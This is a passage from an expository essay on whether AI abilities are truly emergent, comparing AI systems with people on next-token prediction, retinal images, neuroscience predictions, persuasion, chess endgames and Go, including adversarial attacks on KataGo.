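The calculation works quite well on published results. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores for three-digit addition of 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. This rise looks much less like a jump, especially since the last model is about 13 times the size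 of the one before.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-3. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, its arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they tested the models on more sums, every model, including the small ones, did better than chance. A smaller test can miss this ability, because a model that gets one sum in a thousand right has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100.

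They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which gave credit only for matching the right answer exactly or for choosing the right option. They also produced a jump on purpose, using small networks that compressed and rebuilt pictures. Larger networks made steadily smaller errors, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error fell below a cutoff.

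Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks where small models scored close to chance, they found that the probability the models gave to the right answers still rose with size. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing. With two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 per cent goes from no marks to full marks.

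In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Rylan Schaeffer said the mirage exists only because of "the programmers' choice of metric". The paper itself says, more cautiously, that language models may have emergent abilities even though some claimed ones are illusions.

Even if accuracy per token rises smoothly, the jump still matters to someone who needs the whole answer. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten. Tracking accuracy per token should give more warning of the jump, but in practice the warning is often poor. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that forecasts of how well larger models will do on particular tasks have been much less reliable than forecasts of how well they will predict text.

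### Jumps that survive a smoother score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly along the way. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages, models of every size did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the correct token typically gets a probability of about 11 per cent. (The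 number applies only to models trained on the same text and divided into the same tokens.)

A small model can therefore acquire these abilities if it trains for long enough. Du and colleagues mention that a 13-billion-parameter Llama model outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on more text. Scores also rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so only the start of the improvement was sudden.

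To check whether the scoring had caused the threshold, they measured the probability that the models gave to the right option in the two exams. This probability showed the same threshold, but another smooth measure, the Brier score, began to improve earlier. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. It can improve without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that picks one at random with complete certainty scores 1.5 on average, while a model that is also guessing but gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the jumps in one model family, LaMDA, disappeared when measured with the Brier score, so part of the smooth improvement they found may have come from models becoming less overconfident.

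### The same model, trained again

Most studies of model size train one model at each size, because training is expensive. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models from different random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models got larger, the share in the successful group grew gradually.

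A gradual rise in the share of training runs that succeed can look like a jump when only one model of each size is trained. Suppose that 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of runs succeed at four increasing sizes. The most likely result of one run at each size is two failures followed by two successes. That looks like a threshold between the second and third sizes, even though models of the second size sometimes learn the task and models of the third sometimes fail.

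Zhao and colleagues did find a real minimum size. Models with a single layer never learned to do the longer sums, however wide that layer was. With three layers some suddenly could, but most runs succeeded only in larger models. The models still split into those that had learned the method and those that hadn't when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure of error. The result therefore doesn't fully support either side, since individual models either learn the method or don't, while the chance of learning it changes smoothly.

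The researchers couldn't afford to train many large models from scratch, so they took a language model with half a billion parameters, replaced its last layers with random numbers and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10 per cent the copies split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all did about as well as guessing or better. Random guessing on MMLU gives 25 per cent, so the copies near zero were failing to name one of the options. Most of the successful copies had learned only how to answer a multiple-choice question, while some had also recovered knowledge of the subjects.

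Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined what changes inside language models when an ability appears suddenly. They used ten copies of a model at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with versions saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. All the copies at the two largest sizes learned to do it, but some smaller ones never did, and copies of the same size learned it at very different times. When a copy learned the task, the probability it assigned to the right number rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

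The change was in the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterward, one attended to the previous token and another picked out the number to copy. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it. This gave the earlier version most of the missing ability, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the jump.

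They also made an artificial task that shows why progress can stay invisible. The model saw 16 binary digits and had to produce 16 more. Each output digit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input digits were 1. A model that looks at only two of those three digits does no better than guessing, because the third can always reverse the answer. The model's error stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time it found the right digits for one more output. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

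These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody trains a leading commercial model ten times to test whether chance affects its abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, but again in small models. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. It does not settle which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

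*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds with a different scoring method, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and if someone can identify a mechanism behind it. Few of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have been checked in all these ways.

Signs inside a model may also give some warning of a jump. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tested this in simple artificial languages, using training runs that the researchers had altered so that the ability could never appear. The basic warning sign gave no false alarms in ten such runs, but it gave false alarms in all ten runs with a language designed to fool it. A stricter warning, which required several parts of the mechanism to be present together, gave none in either case. That is encouraging, but a warning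 with a true false-alarm rate of 26 per cent would still give none in ten runs about 5 per cent of the time.

### A simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues think most of this argument has little to do with emergence. They say that most of the roughly 100 papers in a recent survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), treat emergence as a sudden improvement. Other papers use the word for any ability that a model wasn't explicitly trained to have. Krakauer and colleagues argue that in physics, a property is emergent when it allows a new and much shorter description of a system that still predicts its behavior. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and total mass, without knowing where any molecule is. The change that makes such a description possible doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

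For example, a network that has learned to multiply whole numbers up to 100 might have stored all 10,000 products separately, or it might have found a general method. Either way, it would get every answer right, and it might have improved suddenly during training. But only the general method can be described much more briefly than the list of answers, and only a network that found it is likely to multiply larger numbers correctly.

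Krakauer and colleagues don't accept good test results as enough to show that an ability is emergent. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so any complicated pattern they form has to come from their interactions. Training, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of a network to fit an enormous amount of human text, and it could in principle put in each ability separately. Krakauer and colleagues call emergence in systems like water "knowledge-out" and emergence in systems like trained networks "knowledge-in", and for knowledge-in they want evidence from inside the system.

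They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

- The parts organise themselves in a new way as their number grows.
- The system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state has its own description.
- The system uses a compressed internal version of its data.
- It finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent the rest.
- What it learned on one task helps it with different ones.

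To meet this standard in a language model, researchers would have to find a few internal variables that predict its behaviour without the details of its parameters. They would also have to show that the model uses these variables, for example by changing one and checking that the output changes as predicted.

The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, which Krakauer and colleagues consider a possible case of compression. But a later analysis suggested that the network relied on a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the internal board determines its moves. They are also interested in a study in which a language model's prediction error dropped sharply as it acquired an internal structure that followed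 grammar.

They conclude that the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models is incomplete. The only case they plainly accept comes from unpublished work by Florentin Guth and Brice Ménard on a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images. The statistical pattern of the features the network had learned changed along with its performance, which suggests that it had reorganised how it represented its data.

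Later experiments by Baherwani and colleagues come closer. They give a short description of what the model does, "Find where this number appeared before and copy what came next", and imposing the corresponding attention patterns brought out the ability. But repeating a list is a very simple skill. For more complicated behaviour, Krakauer and colleagues quote researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, who found that they could apparently describe a model's mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Such behaviour may still be emergent in the physicist's sense if there is a shorter description that nobody has found yet, but not if the large graph is the best description possible.

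### Designed, sudden or superhuman?

Arguments about emergence often mix up whether people designed an ability, whether it arrived suddenly and whether it exceeds what people can do. Any one of these can be true without the other two:

| Example | Designed? | Sudden? | Better than people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A translation program that looks up each word in a dictionary its makers extend every week | Yes | No | No |
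| A small language model that learns to continue a repeated list | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo Zero at Go | No | No | Yes |

The translation program improves slightly with every entry, but anyone fluent in both languages still translates better. Baherwani and colleagues' models abruptly acquired the ability to continue a list of numbers, which a child can do. AlphaGo Zero's strength rose fairly smoothly over days of self-play, and its skill is an emergent capability in the broad sense. Whether that skill meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard for emergence depends on what someone finds inside the network.

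All three can also be true together. A program for multiplying long numbers may give only wrong answers until its programmer writes the last loop, and then immediately outperform everyone in the world. Krakauer and colleagues point out that such a jump doesn't make an ability emergent, because the program was unfinished until then.

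## On which tasks have programs been shown to exceed people?

The rules of Go determine who wins, so DeepMind could show that AlphaGo outplayed Lee Sedol. Outside games, researchers have to design the test, and the result depends on whom they recruit and how they score performance. In such tests, programs have done better than people at guessing the next token of a text, predicting the results of neuroscience studies and persuading strangers in writing. Programs can also tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, which no eye doctor knew how to do.

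A program may outperform people because it has seen more examples than any person, notices what people overlook, remembers more, or works faster. Most of these experiments measured the size of the gap but did not test its cause, with the persuasion study as the main exception.

### Guessing the next token

Early language models wrote worse than people but were better at guessing the next token of a text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested this with an online game. Sixty people, all staff or advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, read random passages from web pages one token at a time. At each step they guessed the next token and then saw the right one. They averaged 29 per cent correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 56 per cent, and a model with only 125 million parameters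 beat every player.

Practice made little difference. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 per cent. The format partly explains the low scores, because many tokens are fragments of words, which models are trained on and people never see. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this removed an unfair handicap or just a lot of rare names that the models had learned and the players hadn't.

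A single guess doesn't show how well someone judges the alternatives. A model gives a probability to each of about 50,000 tokens, which no person could do, so the researchers had 54 people compare two tokens at a time and worked out probabilities from the ratios. Suppose that only three tokens could come next, and that a player thinks "dog" is half as likely as "cat" and "horse" a quarter as likely. The player's probability for "cat" is then:

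1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 57 per cent

In the real test, the researchers compared the right token with a few that a small version of GPT-2 suggested, and estimated the rest of the sum. People did worse than that small model. This is weaker evidence than the guessing game provides, because players could choose only 11 levels of confidence, some found the scoring confusing, and the measure heavily penalises overconfidence. Someone who knows the language well may therefore score low because they are bad at judging odds.

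A person can write well and predict badly, because a writer needs only one good continuation. After "The conference will take place in", any city makes a sensible sentence, but a good predictor has to know which cities hold conferences and how often people write about them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that the models' greater general knowledge may have distorted their comparison with people. That knowledge would distort a test of prediction skill alone, but in a study of human limits it probably explains why the models did better.

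That knowledge seems to depend more on exposure to text than on memory capacity. The 125-million-parameter model takes up about half a gigabyte, a tiny fraction of the 50 terabytes that Zheng and Meister think the brain's synapses could store. But it had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The models in this test are long out of date. Their successors trained on even more text, so the gap has probably widened.

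### A man's retina or a woman's?

In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network could tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The network had an AUC of 0.97, which means that given one random photograph from a man and one from a woman, it scores the man's higher for "male" 97 per cent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the same method estimated people's age to within about three years on average, but identified smokers with an AUC of only 0.71.

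Two years later, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter to a journal, noted that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later networks did confirm that the retina reveals a person's sex, though usually less clearly. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, used photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study that had also supplied some of Google's. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives their network's AUC as 0.93. It classified 86.5 per cent of photographs correctly, but only 78.6 per cent when the photographs came from elsewhere. (An AUC of 0.97 is therefore not an accuracy of 97 per cent, though people often report it as one.)

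The result was weaker still among ordinary patients. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, trained networks on 135,667 photographs from a mixed clinical population and got an AUC of 0.80. With three-dimensional scans of the retina, the AUC was 0.90. The gap from Google's 0.97 may come partly from diseased eyes or poorer pictures and partly from the networks themselves.

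Researchers have only partly worked out what the networks use to judge sex. Korot and colleagues' network relied on the area around the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, while Munk and colleagues' results pointed to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a simple statistical formula based on features that doctors can name and measure: the angles of blood vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc, and the colour around it. Women's discs were more oval, for example, and one of their arteries ran closer to the fovea. In young adults, the formula had an AUC of 0.78.

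The formula, which uses only the named features, comes close to Munk and colleagues' result but falls well short of Google's. This suggests that the best networks also use features nobody has named, or combine the named ones better, though the comparison is rough because the groups of people were different.

Human eyes may still be able to see the difference. Doctors nearly always know a patient's sex before they look at the retina, so they have never had a reason to learn to guess it, or any feedback if they tried. The networks had tens of thousands of labelled examples. A fair test would give doctors a few thousand labelled photographs to practise on and then score them on new ones. Given the measured differences, they would probably beat chance. If they stopped improving at around 0.78 while a network reached 0.93 on the same photographs, it would be reasonable to call the gap a limit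 of human perception.

### Which result is real?

Neuroscientists can't read everything their colleagues publish. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could make use of all that text. Their test, BrainBench, used summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 studies, an expert wrote a second version of the summary with the same background and methods but a different result, for example by changing "increases" to "decreases" wherever necessary. The task was to pick the real version.

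The 171 neuroscientists in the analysis, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, were right 63.4 per cent of the time. Counting only answers from people who rated their own expertise on that item in the top fifth raised the score to just 66.2 per cent. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4 per cent, and each beat the human average. The researchers used the probabilities a model gave to the tokens to measure how surprising each version was to it, and counted the less surprising version as its choice, rather than asking it a question.

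A model could have seen the studies during training, because scientists often post drafts online before publication. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised text, and the models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones. They also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out drafts and the test items, and it still beat the experts.

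Another worry is that the altered sentences were clumsier than the originals. If so, the models should have done well with those sentences alone, but their scores dropped sharply without the background and methods, so they were using information from the whole summary. Clumsy editing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap, though it might explain some of it. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, which would have been a useful safeguard because there were so many ways to compare the groups.

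The human score is an average of individuals, so it is a poor guide to what a team could do. If nine experts each had a 63.4 per cent chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 80 per cent of the time, almost level with the models. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the vote would gain less. Still, the models' advantage over a team would be much smaller than "better than neuroscientists" suggests.

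The models and the experts also found different questions hard. Question difficulty for a model correlated at only 0.15 with difficulty for the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. Luo and colleagues take this as a reason to combine human and machine judgements. The low correlation also suggests that the models weren't reasoning like experts who had read more. In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench. People don't learn neuroscience from reversed text, so the skill seems to come from finding statistical patterns in the literature, without needing to read as people do.

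Exposure to more text is again the most likely explanation. Luo and colleagues further trained one model on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, or roughly 950 million words. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 23 years to read that much, and would forget most of the details. The extra training improved the model's score by only 3 per cent, so the model had evidently learned most of what it needed from its general training.

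In BrainBench, the test-taker chooses between two finished answers. A scientist has to decide which experiment is worth doing, and usually faces far more than two possible outcomes. The models tested date from 2023 or earlier and are weak compared with current ones, but a higher score on BrainBench wouldn't show that a model can decide which experiment to do.

### Persuading strangers in writing

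*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the most recent and most thorough of these comparisons, reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, comprising 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a language model that argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

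The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for bonuses and a top prize of £1,000.

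| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion, compared with the control chat |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| Language models | about 13 points |

During the eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they used 54 per cent more checkable factual claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

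Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI's advantage came from sending longer messages faster. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one, its advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

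The slowed-down AI was therefore only as good as a coached champion. In Bostrom's terms, its advantage came from speed, not quality. The debaters produced only about 3 bits per second, by the same calculation that gave the typist 10, because they also had to read, think and choose their words. The AI was limited by its reader, who would need over a minute to read 294 words at an ordinary pace.

The extra words probably mattered mainly because they contained more factual claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations with human or AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted almost all of the differences in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims predicted them less well, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. These are correlations between groups, so they don't prove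 that adding claims changes minds. The experiment also limited length and speed together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

The study also held the human debaters back. To keep AI-written text out of their messages, the website blocked pasting, and they couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign team with a file of prepared answers could send long messages quickly too. Since speed was the AI's advantage, such a team might close much of the gap, but the study didn't test this.

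In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain. The canvassers had to type in this experiment, although canvassers mostly work by talking to people.

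Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on donations. One conversation with an AI changes opinions more than one with an expert, but it's unclear whether the effects of many conversations would add up.

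### Perfect chess with seven pieces

All four of these abilities came at least partly from training. A chess endgame tablebase surpasses every person without any. It is a database that lists the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces, and a program builds it by working backwards from checkmate. To find all of White's wins with a given set of pieces, the program does the following:

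1. It lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks every checkmate of Black as a win for White in 0 moves.
3. It looks for positions where White has at least one move that leads to a marked position, and marks them as wins too.
4. It looks for positions where every one of Black's moves leads to a marked position, and marks those, because Black can't escape.
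5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds nothing new.

The program then does the same for Black's wins, and any position that is still unmarked is a draw. It also records how long each win takes:

White to move: 1 + the smallest number among the positions White can reach

Black to move: the largest number among the positions Black can reach

White picks the quickest win, and Black delays the loss as long as possible. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program has to complete the tables for those positions first.

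Tablebases now cover all positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, which comes to more than 400 trillion. A person who checked one position a second would need about 13 million years. In the longest of these endings, the stronger side needs nearly 550 moves to force checkmate, while an ordinary game lasts about 40. Grandmasters who play through such a win can't say what most of the moves are for. The pieces seem to wander about for hundreds of moves before anything happens that a player would recognise as progress. (In a real game many of these wins would end as draws, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

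People can learn some of the shorter endings. In the late 1970s the American grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while a tablebase played the defence. With perfect play, this never takes more than 31 moves, but Browne couldn't do it in 50. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move. But nobody has found rules short enough to remember that would guide a player through a win of several hundred moves.

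The programmers did not foresee the longest wins either, but they did engineer the ability to find them. They wrote the whole procedure and can explain why every entry must be right, even when nobody can explain the plan behind the moves. The program exceeds people only through speed and memory. Its play is perfect only because there are few enough positions to list, and a full game of chess has far too many, as does Go, which has even more.

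### How an amateur can beat a superhuman Go program

A Go program has to judge positions it has never seen, and its judgement can be badly wrong. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, to play only against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned from its own moves and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. To make learning feasible, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones.

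Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

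The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran about 4,000 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. Yet the adversary generally plays badly and loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Ratings can't describe these results, because they are based on the assumption that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one.

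People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same method against several other leading programs.

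In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. Within months, the original adversary won almost no games against the new versions. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against a version from May 2023, using a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more thorough repairs would last. By December 2023 KataGo's developers had trained it on many more ring positions. A new adversary still beat it in 65 per cent of games when KataGo ran about 4,000 simulations per move, though *Beyond the Board* reports only 27 per cent at 65,536. Another adversary found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and so loses a large area. The developers added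 both attacks to the training. A further adversary then beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even at 65,536 simulations per move.

They also had an attacker and a defender take turns improving over nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly every attack it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the defender, beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations per move. People would hardly notice the difference between one ring and another, and a beginner can learn to defend against all of them, but the network seems to have learned each kind of ring separately.

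The vulnerable programs listed in *Adversarial policies in Go* all used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbouring areas and might fail to recognise a long ring. To test whether this caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional strength but could be beaten by the same trick. They now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits a mistake they both make.

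These weaknesses haven't made people competitive in ordinary games. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour in every game. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the handicap gave him an estimated 99 per cent chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and a lead worth about 18.5 points. He won that game by 11.5 points, so KataGo had made up about 7. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating it consistently even with the two stones. Before the match he had said that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

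Shin had prepared for months, and he won the last game by calmly securing territory, not with a ring. His result was still better than many experts had predicted, and the commentator Park Jung-sang attributed it to ten years of training with AI. By comparison, the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment had only eight hours of coaching, so they may be able to learn more than the experiment could show.

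The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the program that played Shin had the same weakness. The versions they tested were superhuman against anyone who tried to play good Go, but not against someone who had learned the particular kind of bad play that exploited the weakness. A seven-piece tablebase has no such weakness, because the program that built it examined every possible reply, however odd.

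The table sets out these comparisons together, with "emergent" in its broad sense.

| Task | Human group | Result | Limit probably exceeded | Emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the next token | 60 volunteers | 29% right, against 56% for GPT-3 | Exposure | Yes |
| Telling sex from a retinal photograph | Eye doctors, who knew of no method | AUC of 0.80 to 0.97 for the networks | Perception, or only lack of practice | Yes |
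| Picking the real result of a neuroscience study | 171 neuroscientists, working alone | 63% right, against 81% for the models | Exposure and memory | Yes |
| Changing opinions by text | 43 elite debaters after coaching | AI ahead by 4.1 points, or level at human speed | Speed | Partly: the arguments came from training, the speed from the hardware |
| Raising donations by text | 18 professional canvassers | 6.6 pence, against 21.3 for the AI | Probably speed, but not tested | Partly, for the same reason |
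| Chess endings with up to seven pieces | Everyone | Perfect play | Speed and memory | No |
| Go | Top professionals | Program wins even games, but loses to people who know its weakness | Exposure and speed | Yes |

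## Can people understand what the programs find?

Like Shin Jin-seo, many players have learned from programs that can beat them, and mathematicians have borrowed ideas from a proof that a language model found. A harder test of human understanding came in November 2026, when a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic and its language model, Claude, produced a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Computers confirmed it within a day. People are still working out why the argument works, but a rewrite five days later removed more than 99 per cent of the lines.

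### Lessons from chess and Go

AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, and it gives no reasons for its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched its network for ideas that strong players didn't already have, and then tried to teach them. (The journal PNAS published a version of the study in 2025.)

The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, such that

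v · z (line AlphaZero preferred) > v · z (line its search rejected)

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. If the same weights gave the preferred line a higher total in many positions, they might stand for something the network used to judge a plan. The researchers called this a concept, even if no player had a name for it.

The researchers then threw out most of the candidate concepts. They kept a concept only if a weaker network chose AlphaZero's moves more often after training on positions that illustrated the concept. They also checked that it fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, as a sign that it was new to people.

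Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. Then they studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally they tried new positions of the same kinds. All four improved after learning from examples alone.

This is good evidence that people can learn some of what AlphaZero's network contains, but it doesn't show whether they can learn the rest, because the researchers had removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn. Four players are also too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of ordinary practice or of getting used to AlphaZero's style.

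Go offers a much larger sample, though nobody controlled what the players studied. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have chosen. If the program's move gives a 52 per cent chance and the player's gives 49, the player's move is 3 percentage points worse.

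Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more moves that no one had played before in the same situation, and these new moves were better than new moves had been in earlier years. So players weren't all just copying the same few openings from the programs. But moves score well when they agree with a program, so a player who has memorised a program's reply can get full marks without knowing why it is good.

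### Dots one unit apart

A mathematician who uses a result usually needs to know why it is true, because the reasons determine where else it applies. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, and people managed to understand why the conjecture is false.

The question is how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with points one unit apart, each point has four neighbours at that distance, which gives about 2n pairs when each pair is counted once. If the grid is shrunk until five spacings make one unit, each point still has four neighbours one unit away along its row and column. Because 3² + 4² = 5², it also has eight that are three spacings away in one direction and four in the other. These twelve neighbours per point give about 6n pairs.

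Other distances allow still more combinations, so the number of pairs per point keeps rising as the grid grows, but extremely slowly. The model's proof showed that some arrangements do much better than the grid, which disproved Erdős's conjecture that none could.

Mathematicians rewrote the proof for human readers and soon adapted it to another problem. Adapting a proof is a stronger sign of understanding than following it line by line, because it requires knowing which steps would still work for a different problem.

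### What Riemann guessed

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A simple estimate, x ÷ log x, gives about 72,400. A better one, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,630. If the hypothesis is true, the better estimate can never be wrong by more than

√x × log x ÷ 8π

for any x above about 2,700. At one million this is 1,000 × 13.8 ÷ 25.1, or about 550, and the actual error is only about 130.

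Bernhard Riemann reached his guess in 1859 through the zeta function:

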